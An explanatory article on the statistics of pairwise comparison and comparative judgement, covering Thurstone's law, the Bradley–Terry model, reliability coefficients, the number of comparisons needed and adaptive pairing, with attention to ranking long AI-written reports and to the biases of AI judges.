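# How reliable is pairwise comparison for judging long, complex model responses?

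## How pairwise comparison turns choices into scores

Pairwise comparison measures quality by asking people which of two pieces of work is better. A statistical model combines many such choices, usually from several judges, into a score for each piece. Psychologists developed the method in the 1920s on material such as handwriting samples. Schools and exam boards later adopted it for essays and portfolios, under the name comparative judgement. AI developers now use it both to rank language models and to train them. Some of the work they ask judges to compare is very long, such as a research report of dozens of pages or the files an AI agent produces over hours of work.

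Suppose two judges compare the same pair of 20-page AI-written reports on whether a city should replace its water mains. Each report cites about sixty sources, and each judge has an afternoon, so neither can check every claim. One judge prefers Report A because its argument is easier to follow. The other also picks A, after opening five of its sources and finding that they support the text. But A's main cost estimate is based on a misreading of a source that neither judge opened. The two wins for A directly show only that the judges agree, not that they are right.

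### From lifted weights to exam scripts

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person who compares the same two specimens twice does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the perceived quality of a specimen varies from one look to the next. Each specimen has a most common impression, and the other impressions scatter around it in a bell curve. The specimen that makes the stronger impression in a given comparison wins. The scatter seldom reverses the order of two specimens that are far apart in quality, so the better one wins nearly every time. When they are close, the wins split almost evenly. The proportion of wins therefore gives the distance between them, without anyone having to assign a score.

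In its general form the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the scatter in people's impressions of each. r is the correlation between the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that matches the share of comparisons the first specimen wins. Thurstone listed five cases of the law, each easier to calculate than the last but dependent on more assumptions. The simplest assumes equal scatter for all specimens, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". Bramley (2007) points out in *Paired comparison methods* that exam researchers nonetheless use this version, although exam scripts are far more complex than anything Thurstone measured. Thurstone also thought it safe to pool different people's choices on handwriting or English composition only if the group was not split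 by prejudices for or against particular features of the work.

Later advocates also associated Thurstone with the idea that people compare more consistently than they rate. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, illustrate this with weights. People's guesses at the weight of a single object vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. The same idea appears in AI textbooks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Thurstone's 1927 paper does not make this argument, and it starts from the premise that comparisons are themselves inconsistent.

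A firmer reason to expect some gain from comparing is that it cancels out a judge's severity. A judge's impression of a piece can be modeled as the piece's quality, minus the judge's severity, plus random error. When the judge compares two pieces, the severity is the same for both, so it drops out. An examiner who would give two essays 52 and 58 makes the same choice as a colleague who would give them 64 and 70. But a bias cancels only if it applies equally to both pieces. If a judge likes confident prose and only one of two reports has it, that preference still affects the result.

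There is less direct evidence than is commonly assumed that people compare better than they rate. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that supporters seldom cite anything beyond Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming held that every judgement is a comparison, but also that such judgements are "little better than ordinal". In one test, reported in *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement*, examiners' comparisons did match the scripts' marks better than their absolute judgements did. They put 66% of pairs of history scripts and 78% of pairs of physics scripts in the same order as the marks, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

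British exam boards began using pairwise comparison in the 1990s to check whether the same grade represented the same standard at different boards. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004), a researcher at the Cambridge exam board, proposed replacing marking with it. He argued that marking adds up many tiny judgements on the assumption that the total equals the overall verdict, when examiners could give that verdict directly by comparing scripts. Scanned scripts and web browsers made this practical. In e-scape, a government-commissioned project, 28 teachers compared students' portfolios online. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, then had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays, none longer than two pages.

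### The Bradley–Terry model

Most current work replaces Thurstone's bell curve with a very similar one, the logistic curve, which is easier to compute. The result is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If piece A has score a and piece B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The unit of the scores is the logit. Each extra logit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

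| A's lead over B | Odds that A wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 logit | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 logits | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a high score does not mean that a piece is good. The best of forty bad reports can score 3 logits above the average of the set. The size of a logit can also differ between exercises because, as Bramley explains, it depends on how finely the judges discriminate between the pieces. A 1-logit gap among legal memos may not represent the same difference in quality as one among geography essays.

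In an invented example, fifteen judges compare three reports, A, B and C, and each judge sees every pair once.

| Pair | Result | Odds | Natural log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| A against C | 12–3 | 4 | 1.39 |

The gap between two scores, measured in logits, is the log of the odds. If B is set at 0, A scores 0.69 and C scores −0.69. The third row fits these scores, since the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If nobody had compared A with C, the first two rows would still have been enough to place them 1.39 logits apart and predict that A would win 80% of the time. This is why judges can skip most pairs. The 564 geography essays form 158,766 possible pairs, but the judges made only about 3,450 choices.

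Real choices never fit so neatly, so a program searches for the scores that fit them best. It starts from rough scores based on wins and losses, works out how many wins those scores predict for each piece, and adjusts them until the predicted wins match the actual ones. In the example, the scores predict that A wins 10 of its 15 comparisons with B and 12 of its 15 with C, which matches its actual total of 22 wins. Simple win counts would have put the three reports in the same order. The model matters more when some pieces have been compared with stronger pieces than others have, but even then its advantage is often small. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores were less reliable and valid than modelled ones in only about a fifth of cases.

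Each score also has a standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance. Jones and Davies calculate it by multiplying a piece's chance of winning by its chance of losing for every comparison it took part in, adding up the products, and dividing 1 by the square root of the total. For report A that gives 1/√5.73, or about 0.42 logits. A appeared in 30 comparisons, and its lead of 0.69 over B is still in some doubt. That figure of 30 is called comparisons per piece, and it counts each comparison once for each of its two pieces. A piece that wins every comparison has no finite score, because the data cannot show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest, so software usually extrapolates one.

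### Three uses with different needs

An exam board needs a reliable score for every essay, since each one belongs to a student. Several judges must therefore compare each essay with several others. In the geography trial, each essay took part in about 12 comparisons. A developer who wants to find the best of forty AI-written reports has the same need and has to pay for the reading, because comparing two 20-page reports means reading 40 pages.

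Leaderboards of AI models are different because they score the model, not any one response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, use the example of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two models. Its data at that time covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A particular answer may get only one vote, but the votes are spread over so many prompts that the effects of an odd prompt or a careless voter average out, while a taste that most voters share still affects the scores. Even a precise score for a model doesn't establish whether a particular response is good.

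To use comparisons in training, developers first collect preference labels, each recording only that someone chose one response to a prompt over another. They use these labels to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and the penalty for each pair is the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the recorded choice. A network that scores the chosen response 1 logit higher than the other incurs a penalty of 0.31, while one that scores it 1 logit lower incurs 1.31. Developers can then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

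Sun and colleagues stress that these data are sparse. Each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 choices, too few to estimate a separate score for each. Every response has either won all its comparisons or lost them all, and in that case the Bradley–Terry model has no finite score for it. The reward model avoids this problem by learning which features go with winning across thousands of pairs. That makes single labels usable, but a habit common among labellers can also become part of what the model rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

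Collecting a single label per pair is far from the original method. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law of comparative judgment ideally applies when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. A single label doesn't show whether a pair would divide judges 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely a fresh group of similar judges would reproduce the scores, while validity is how well the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Scores can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his own scale "frankly subjective", and the only checks he claimed for it were of internal consistency.

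Some advocates of pairwise comparison have come close to equating reliability with validity. If many judges agree that one piece is better, Pollitt asked in 2009, "isn't that the best evidence for validity we could ask for?" Kelly and colleagues respond with a chemistry exercise in which students and teachers separately compared the same kind of work. Both groups produced very consistent scales, with reliability estimates of .893 and .874. But the students had favoured factual recall and the teachers scientific explanation, and high reliability could not show which group was measuring understanding of the experiment.

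Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never took validity for granted and that researchers have to test it each time. Their group checked comparative scores against established tests, exam grades and specially written rubrics, and generally found positive correlations. They also found that research mathematicians scored mathematical work consistently, while postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since age 16 gave unreliable scores that agreed only modestly with the experts' scores. All of these checks depend on something outside the comparisons. For the report on water mains, the equivalent would be checking the cost estimate against its source.

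Adding judges does not replace that check. Suppose Report A's cost estimate is wrong, but nine in ten judges prefer the report because the estimate looks authoritative, and none of them opens the source. This is a shared error, a mistake most judges make in the same direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A leads by the log of 9, or 2.2 logits. With ten judges, the standard error of that lead is about 1.05 logits. With a thousand judges who choose in the same proportion, it falls to about 0.11, but the lead stays at 2.2 logits.

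## How the reliability of a ranking is measured

Some of the distance between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects a difference that the judges perceive, and some is luck. A report that happens to win three close comparisons scores higher than it should, and its opponents score lower. Researchers usually estimate the share of luck with one of two coefficients. Scale separation reliability (SSR) uses the standard errors of the scores, so it requires only one ranking. Split-halves reliability compares two rankings of the same reports, each from a different half of the judges. A value of 1 would mean no luck, and a value of 0 would mean only luck. The two coefficients can have very different values for the same judging exercise.

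### Scale separation reliability

Each estimated score consists of a true score plus an error. "True" has a narrow meaning here: it is the score a piece would settle at if judges like these kept comparing it indefinitely. If they would all go on overrating a report, its true score is too high as well. As long as the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up:

variance of estimated scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

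The left-hand side, SD², comes straight from the ranking. For the errors, researchers square the standard error of each piece and take the average, which gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Subtracting it from SD² leaves the variance of the true scores, and SSR is that variance as a share of the total:

SSR = (SD² − MSE)/SD²

Suppose the scores of forty AI-written reports have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and so a variance of 4. If the mean squared error is 0.8, the variance of the true scores is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, and SSR is 3.2/4 = 0.8. The true scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, twice the typical error of 0.9.

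Even with an SSR of .8, about 15% of all pairs of reports are in the wrong order, assuming the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed. Most of these pairs are close together in the ranking. In this example, the standard error of the difference between two reports is about 1.3 logits, so a lead of 1 logit at the top of the ranking could easily be due to chance.

The formula used in comparative judgement comes from Rasch measurement, a family of models for tests in which people answer questions. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, objected that nobody had checked whether it means the same thing when essays are compared with each other. Some researchers interpret it as a measure of internal consistency, and others as a prediction of how closely a second panel of judges would reproduce the scores.

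Most users want the forecast, but the formula leaves out who made each choice, which a forecast would require. A piece's standard error depends on how many comparisons it appeared in and how close they were, so forty choices by one judge count as much as one choice each by forty judges.

### Split-halves reliability

To calculate split-halves reliability, researchers divide the judges at random into two groups after all the comparisons are in. They fit the Bradley–Terry model separately to each group's choices, which gives every piece two scores, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because a single division could give an unusual correlation by chance, they repeat the procedure 100 or 1,000 times with new random groups and report the average or median correlation.

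For an ordinary test, researchers usually get two halves by splitting the questions. The equivalent here would be to split the essays, but Verhavert and colleagues explain that this can break up the network of comparisons and leave some essays with wrong scores or none. Another advantage of splitting by judge is that a judge with odd taste can affect only one of the two rankings, so that judge's taste lowers the correlation between them.

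The split-halves figure underestimates the reliability of the full ranking, even when the judges differ only by chance, because each half's ranking uses only half the data. A report that took part in 20 comparisons takes part in about 10 in each half, which roughly doubles the error variance of its score. In the example of the forty reports, the true variance stays at 3.2 but the error variance rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The expected correlation between the halves is therefore 3.2/(3.2 + 1.6), or .67, although the full ranking has a reliability of .8.

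The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If T is the true variance and E the error variance of the full ranking, the halves correlate at r = T/(T + 2E), while the reliability of the full ranking is T/(T + E). Solving the first expression for E and putting the result into the second gives

corrected reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a full panel's ranking from the correlation between the rankings of its two halves. It raises a correlation of .67 to .80, and one of .79 to .88. Psychologists devised the formula for tests made up of separate questions, so its justification doesn't fully apply to panels of judges. It also can't correct for disagreement that arises because the two halves prefer different things, since it assumes that more data of the same kind would bring their rankings closer together.

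Survey researchers use the same correction. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares language models' predictions with real respondents' answers. The researchers split the respondents into random halves 1,000 times. For differences in answers by ideology, the two halves correlated at only .35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at .47. Each half contains sampling noise and the prediction contains none, so the prediction can be closer to either half than the halves are to each other. For the same reason, an AI judge could match a human panel better than a second human panel does.

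### What 101 judging sessions show

The largest comparison of the two coefficients is by Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. They searched for studies published since 2010, found 102 that qualified, and requested the judges' original choices. They obtained data from 33 of these studies and eight other reports, covering 101 judging sessions in total. About three-quarters of the sessions came from education. In the rest, judges compared items such as food samples, images of solar eruptions, and Brazilian government ministries. The median session had 22 judges and 40 pieces. Kinnear and colleagues recalculated everything from the raw choices, partly because some published SSR figures may have come from a faulty version of the formula.

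| | SSR | Split-halves reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Median | .91 | .79 |
| Range | .51 to .99 | .26 to .99 |
| Sessions above .70 | 95% | 67% |

Researchers commonly treat .70 as the minimum reliability for an acceptable scale. Nearly every session met this threshold by SSR, but a third fell short by split-halves reliability. Part of the gap arises because split-halves reliability compares rankings that each use only half the data. Correcting for this raises the median from .79 to .88. Another part comes from the 19 sessions that used adaptive pairing, which inflates SSR. The closer analysis therefore included only the 64 sessions known to be non-adaptive.

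In those sessions the two coefficients correlated at .86, and the best-fitting line was split-halves reliability = 1.961 × SSR − 0.990. Applying the Spearman–Brown correction to points on that line shows how much of the difference between the two coefficients remains.

| SSR | Split-halves reliability on the fitted line | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | .77 | .87 |
| .80 | .58 | .73 |
| .70 | .38 | .55 |

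The corrected figure is almost the same as the SSR when the SSR is .90, but well below it when the SSR is .70. This suggests that a new panel would reproduce a ranking with an SSR of .70 much less closely than the SSR implies. Few sessions had an SSR that low, so the figure in the bottom row is a rough estimate.

Individual sessions can fall much further from the line. One had an SSR of .76, above the usual minimum, but a split-halves reliability of only .26, or .41 after correction. If scores are normally distributed, two rankings that correlate at .26 put about 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The session came from an unpublished study with nine novice judges, so each split compared four judges with five. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that the low number of judgements may have lowered the split-halves reliability, because this measure is particularly sensitive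 to differences of opinion.

Their advice to require an SSR of at least .8 is based on a further test. They again divided each session's judges at random into two groups, but this time calculated SSR from one group alone and compared it with the correlation between the two groups' scores. Both figures are then based on the same amount of data, and the second group stands in for a new panel of the same size. The single group's SSR was above .8 in 35 sessions, and in 32 of these (91%) the two groups' scores correlated above .7. Of the 26 sessions with an SSR above .85, 25 had a correlation above .7.

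An SSR of .8 makes it likely that a second panel would agree at .7 or better, though about one session in eleven fell short. Kinnear and colleagues consider SSR sufficient for routine work, but recommend also reporting split-halves reliability when the application is substantially new, for example when the pieces may be hard to judge. Long AI-written reports fit that description. The two figures are most likely to differ when the panel has only a few experts.

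Verhavert and colleagues had judged SSR more favorably. They used 27 sets of comparisons from 26 groups of judges and split each group in half in every possible way, up to a limit of 1,000 splits. They concluded that the whole group's SSR was "a quite good estimate" of the correlation between its halves. But their margins allowed SSR to exceed that correlation by as much as .4, and they had decided beforehand to accept differences of up to .5. Under that standard, an SSR of .8 and a split-halves correlation of .4 would count as agreement.

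Their data included a few exercises in which separate groups judged the same work, which is a stricter test than splitting one group. A group's SSR was at most about .15 below or .3 above the correlation between groups. This supports using SSR as a rough forecast of how closely another panel would agree, though the error is large enough to matter for any single exercise.

### When SSR is too high

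With real judges, nobody knows the true scores, so neither coefficient can be checked directly. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) avoided this problem in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* by using a simulation. They assigned true scores to imaginary pieces, generated choices from the Bradley–Terry model, and estimated the scores from those choices. They then calculated the actual reliability as the squared correlation between the true and estimated scores, and compared it with SSR. They used sets of 20 to 100 pieces and five levels of true variance from 0 to 3, and ran each combination 100 times.

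SSR usually came close to the actual reliability by about 30 comparisons per piece, and often much sooner. It was less accurate when the pieces hardly differed. With 30 pieces of equal quality, the correct SSR is 0, but the estimate stayed too high until each piece had taken part in about 25 comparisons, because chance wins had spread the scores out and subtracting the mean squared error did not remove all of that spread. The estimate was similarly too high early on for sets of 20 pieces with a true variance of 0.5. A real exercise is a single run, and SSR could be too high in a single run even where it was too low on average.

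Those simulated judges all applied the same standard of quality. In earlier work, Crompvoets and colleagues found that SSR can also overstate reliability when judges look for different things. They advise using it only when the pairing is not adaptive, the judges share a standard, and the true variance is at least 1. The organiser controls the first condition, but the other two are hard to confirm from the ranking.

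The excess probably arises because SSR ignores who made each choice. Suppose Report A is densely written and appears in 20 comparisons, ten of them made by one judge who dislikes dense prose. That judge will tend to vote against A every time. Those ten votes express a single opinion, but the standard error is as small as it would be for 20 independent votes. SSR therefore counts part of that judge's taste as a real difference between reports, and a panel without that judge would rank A differently.

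Two recent proposals try to address these weaknesses. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) object that SSR depends on a single best estimate of each score. Their model estimates a range of plausible scores and ranks for each piece, and their replacement coefficient compares the spread between pieces with the uncertainty about each. In simulations, the coefficient rose as the ranking became more accurate. It is still an internal measure, calculated without comparison to an outside ranking.

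*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) presents a method that estimates a consensus ranking, how closely each judge follows it, and any consistent pattern in how individual judges depart from it. On four sets of real judgements of language models, the method predicted unseen choices better than simpler models did, especially when the judges' disagreements mattered to the result. For a panel of lawyers comparing memos, this kind of analysis could distinguish a lawyer who chooses carelessly from one who consistently values caution over brevity, which a single coefficient can't do.

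### Coffee, ice cream and pizza

Collecting more comparisons doesn't always produce a high SSR. Three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed had more than 100 comparisons per piece and still fell below .8. All three came from *Estimates of relative acceptability from paired preference tests* (Luckett, Burns and Jenkinson, 2020), in which members of the public tasted pairs of cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas and said which they preferred.

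With that many comparisons, a shortage of data can't explain the low SSR. A piece in 100 fairly even comparisons has a standard error of about 0.2 logits, which gives a squared error of only 0.04. For SSR to stay below .8, the true scores must have a standard deviation of less than 0.4 logits. A coffee one standard deviation above the average would then beat an average coffee in fewer than 60% of tastings. The scores were this close because people liked different coffees and their choices largely cancelled out, not because they needed more practice at spotting the best one.

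If the tasting had gone on until each coffee had 400 comparisons, the squared error would have fallen to 0.01. With a true standard deviation of 0.4 logits, SSR would have been about .94, but the drinkers would still have split about 60 to 40 over the same two coffees. A high SSR can therefore mean that a large panel has measured a slight average preference very precisely. The 60–40 split is more useful to someone choosing one report for one reader.

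The coffee tasters and the nine novices show two different effects of disagreement. Each taster compared only three pairs, so no one person's taste had much influence, and the disagreement produced small gaps and a low SSR. When a small panel is used and each member makes many comparisons, each person's taste has far more influence, and the SSR can look acceptable even though the two halves of the panel produce different rankings. Expert evaluation of long documents usually relies on small panels like this because qualified readers are scarce.

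Despite the low figures, the food scores were meaningful as averages, even though they described few individual tasters well. Luckett and colleagues found that scores from paired choices generally correlated very well with average ratings of how much people liked each product, though this varied somewhat by food.

### Spread and consensus

Both coefficients also depend on which pieces are in the set. Suppose forty reports all come from one strong model, and their scores have a variance of 1.6. With a mean squared error of 0.8, SSR is .5. Now add ten much weaker reports that score 5 logits lower. If the standard errors stay about the same, the variance rises to 5.6 and SSR to .86. The judges are no better at ordering the original forty reports, which may be the only ones of interest. Split-halves reliability would rise too, because both halves of the panel would put the weaker reports at the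 bottom.

This makes it risky to compare coefficients between exercises. A panel with a coefficient of .90 on essays from a whole school year may be no more careful than one with .70 on the finalists in a competition. The standard errors, or the estimated chance that the top two pieces are in the wrong order, are more informative for decisions about a few strong candidates.

Neither coefficient can show whether the ranking is right. *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022) describes the rank order as representing the judges' shared consensus. Verhavert and colleagues tested whether SSR could stand for a "correlation with the truth", with mixed results. They treated the full panel's ranking as the truth and compared it with the ranking by half the panel, so a mistake shared by the whole panel would have counted as truth.

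Consistency is easier to separate from correctness with AI judges, because researchers can rerun a judge at will and alter what it reads. A judge that always chose the response on the left would have perfect repeat reliability, even though it ignored the quality of the responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of pairs of responses. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above .95 but strongly favoured responses in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position 50% of the time, but Qwen picked its favoured position about 69% of the time. The strongest models had much less of this bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of 50%.

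A consistent judge can also miss what it is supposed to assess. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven AI judges grade whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers then made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When an edit changed only the style, the judges kept their verdict about 94% of the time. When an edit made the claim broader or more certain, so that the verdict should have changed, the judges changed it only 32% of the time.

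## How many comparisons are needed, and whether choosing pairs adaptively saves any

A panel can make a ranking more reliable by comparing more pairs, but each extra comparison means reading two more pieces of work. Published advice ranges from 10 to 41 comparisons per piece, and much of that variation comes from different targets and ways of counting.

### The published advice

In 2019 Verhavert's group pooled the results of 49 educational assessments. According to Kinnear and colleagues, the group found that a ranking needs 10 to 14 comparisons per piece to reach an SSR of .70, and 26 to 37 to reach .90. Kinnear and colleagues concluded from their own, larger collection of judging sessions that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, which they present as the more lenient advice.

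Their ten, however, is the number of comparisons to collect for every piece in the set. Each comparison involves two pieces, so each piece takes part in 20. For 100 essays that means 1,000 comparisons, and an organiser who assumed each piece should take part in only ten would collect 500. The number to compare with the older advice is therefore 20. It is for a target SSR of .8, so it falls between the two older figures, below the one for .90.

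For hard-to-judge material, where they also want split-halves reliability, Kinnear and colleagues advise collecting 20 times as many comparisons as there are pieces. That gives 40 comparisons per piece, because each comparison involves two pieces. The symbols in the same sentence give only 20 per piece, but they already recommend 20 for ordinary cases, so they probably meant 40. For long AI-written reports, 40 is also the safer figure.

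The highest recommendation, 41 comparisons per piece, is for making SSR itself trustworthy. It comes from simulations by Crompvoets and colleagues in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, where a small set of fairly similar pieces needed that many before SSR dependably came within .10 of the actual reliability. Coming within .05 took 72 comparisons per piece, and within .03 took 112. A ranking can be reliable with far fewer comparisons, but its SSR is then weak evidence that it is.

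| Aim | Comparisons per piece | Comparisons for 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SSR of .70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| SSR of .80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| SSR of .90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| SSR within .10 of the actual reliability | 41 | 2,050 |

Within a single exercise, early comparisons raise reliability more than later ones. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022), 15 examiners compared economics essays from the International Baccalaureate. SSR reached .50 after 8 comparisons per essay, .70 after 10 and .80 after 13. More than doubling the comparisons, to 30 per essay, raised it by another .11, to .91.

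Across the 64 non-adaptive sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, the number of comparisons accounted for only 28% of the variation in SSR. Sessions with twice as many comparisons had an SSR only about .02 higher on average. Some sessions already had so many comparisons that more could hardly help. But the sessions also differed in how far apart the pieces were in quality, which can change the number of comparisons needed several times over.

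### Why the spread of quality matters so much

In the standard error formula given earlier, each comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the piece's chance of winning. The value is highest, at 0.25, when the two pieces are evenly matched. When one of them wins 88% of the time it is only about 0.10, because the result is nearly a foregone conclusion. For a piece with n comparisons, therefore,

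error variance ≈ 1/(n × average p(1 − p))

Since reliability is the true share of the total variance, a reliability of R requires

n ≈ R/(1 − R) × 1/(true variance × average p(1 − p))

R/(1 − R) is 4 when the reliability R is .8 and 9 when it is .9. A reliability of .9 therefore requires about 2.25 times as many comparisons as .8, whatever the material. The rest of the formula depends on the spread of the true scores. The figures below assume normally distributed true scores and random pairing.

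| Standard deviation of true scores | Chance that a piece one standard deviation above average beats an average one | Average p(1 − p) | Comparisons per piece for .8 | Comparisons per piece for .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 88% | 0.120 | 8 | 19 |
| 1.5 logits | 82% | 0.146 | 12 | 27 |
| 1 logit | 73% | 0.182 | 22 | 50 |
| 0.5 logits | 62% | 0.225 | 71 | 160 |

When the pieces are closer in quality, each comparison gives slightly more information, but the differences to be detected shrink much faster. The usual advice of 20 comparisons per piece suits a spread of about 1 logit. That is more than enough for a year group's essays that range from excellent to barely legible, but far too few for a set of similar pieces.

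All these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the approximation treats the opponents' scores as known, when in practice they contain error too, especially early on. For the economics essays, whose true scores had a standard deviation of about 2 logits, the approximation predicts a reliability of .86 after 13 comparisons and .94 after 30. The examiners' choices gave .80 and .91. After only 8 comparisons, the predicted reliability is .80 but the actual SSR was .50, so the approximation is too inaccurate to use for very small exercises.

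Strong AI models tend to produce responses of similar quality, which take more comparisons to rank reliably. Suppose a developer asks several of them for forty reports on the same question, and all forty are competent. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a reliability of .8 takes about 1,420 comparisons. Forty reports form only 780 pairs, so the panel would have to judge nearly every pair twice. With a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, about 240 comparisons would be enough. The developer can't know the spread in advance, but a pilot gives some indication. If judges split almost evenly on most of the pilot pairs, the full exercise will need many comparisons.

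Finding the best report may also not be worth the extra comparisons. When all the reports lie within about a logit of each other, the second-best is only slightly worse than the best by the judges' own standard. The extra comparisons make more sense if small differences in quality have large consequences, or if the developer wants to compare the models' averages over many questions rather than individual reports.

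### What the comparisons cost

Schools already work to 20 comparisons per piece. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) cites No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, as saying that a school submitting 100 pieces would normally make 1,000 comparisons of two pieces each. If a pair of short essays takes 3.5 minutes, that is 58 hours of judging, or about three hours each for twenty teachers. If a pair of long reports takes 40 minutes, it is 667 hours.

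| Spread of true scores | Comparisons for 100 pieces at a reliability of .8 | Hours at 3.5 minutes each | Hours at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 logits | 600 | 35 | 400 |
| 1 logit | 1,100 | 64 | 733 |
| 0.5 logits | 3,550 | 207 | 2,367 |

The bottom right-hand figure is more than a full working year for one person. If the judges have to be lawyers or scientists, few organisations will pay for it. The rest can rank fewer pieces, accept a less reliable ranking, or try to learn more from each comparison, which is the aim of adaptive pairing.

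### Pairing pieces by their current scores

Random pairing produces many comparisons between a very good piece and a very poor one, with predictable results. An adaptive program uses earlier results to avoid such pairs. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes how this worked in e-scape, a portfolio project at Goldsmiths, University of London, whose software Pollitt helped design.

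Every portfolio took part in each round of judging. The first round paired portfolios at random. Then, up to the fourth round, the program paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimated a score for every portfolio at the end of each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the better portfolio should win two times in three. Judges found such pairs acceptable, and each result still gave about 90% as much information as one from a perfectly even match. The exercise stopped after 17 rounds with a reported reliability of .95.

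Pollitt expected savings like those of computer-adaptive tests, which choose each question to suit the student and can need half as many questions as an ordinary test. The p(1 − p) formula gives a rough upper limit on the savings in comparative judgement. With a spread of 1.5 logits, random pairs average 0.146 and even pairs would give 0.25, so matching could save at most about 42% of the comparisons. With a spread of 0.5 logits, random pairs already average 0.225, so matching could save at most 10%. Adaptive pairing can therefore save the smallest share of comparisons when the pieces are close in quality, which is also when the most comparisons are needed.

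Adaptive exercises have nevertheless reported very high reliability, such as the SSR of .97 in Whitehouse and Pollitt's geography trial, which used about 12 comparisons per essay. Even if every comparison had been between equally matched essays, the mean squared error would have been at least 0.33. For SSR to reach .97 with errors that large, the estimated scores must have a standard deviation of at least 3.3 logits. An essay one standard deviation above average would then beat an average essay 96% of the time. Experienced examiners might conceivably agree that strongly about two-page essays, but choosing pairs adaptively can also produce such a spread by itself.

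### How matching stretches the scale

Suppose sixteen reports are equally good and the judges choose between them by tossing a coin. After four Swiss rounds, exactly one report has won all four comparisons, each against an opponent that was also unbeaten when they met. Because a win over a strong opponent raises a Bradley–Terry score more than a win over a weak one, this report gets a very high score. If it then loses to another highly rated report, its score barely falls. Under random pairing, it would soon have met reports with average scores and lost to some of them, which would have brought its score back towards the average.

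The same thing happens in reverse at the bottom. Lucky and unlucky reports are rarely compared with each other, so few results contradict the gap between their scores. Matching makes each standard error a little smaller, but it mainly pushes the scores apart. SSR compares the errors with the spread of the scores, so it rises even though the judges have detected no difference between the reports.

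The fault arises because choosing pairs adaptively changes which results tend to occur. Hamilton and Tawn show that the model gives the same scores for the same choices between the same pairs, however the organiser came to choose the pairs. They compare this to experiments that stop after a set number of successes. If someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times, the share of heads averages 50%. If they stop at the first head, it averages 69%, although the share is calculated the same way.

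Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment first showed the size of the effect in simulations. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above .8 even when the choices were purely random and the ranking therefore contained no information. That SSR would pass the threshold Kinnear and colleagues now recommend for ordinary exercises.

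### The essay experiment

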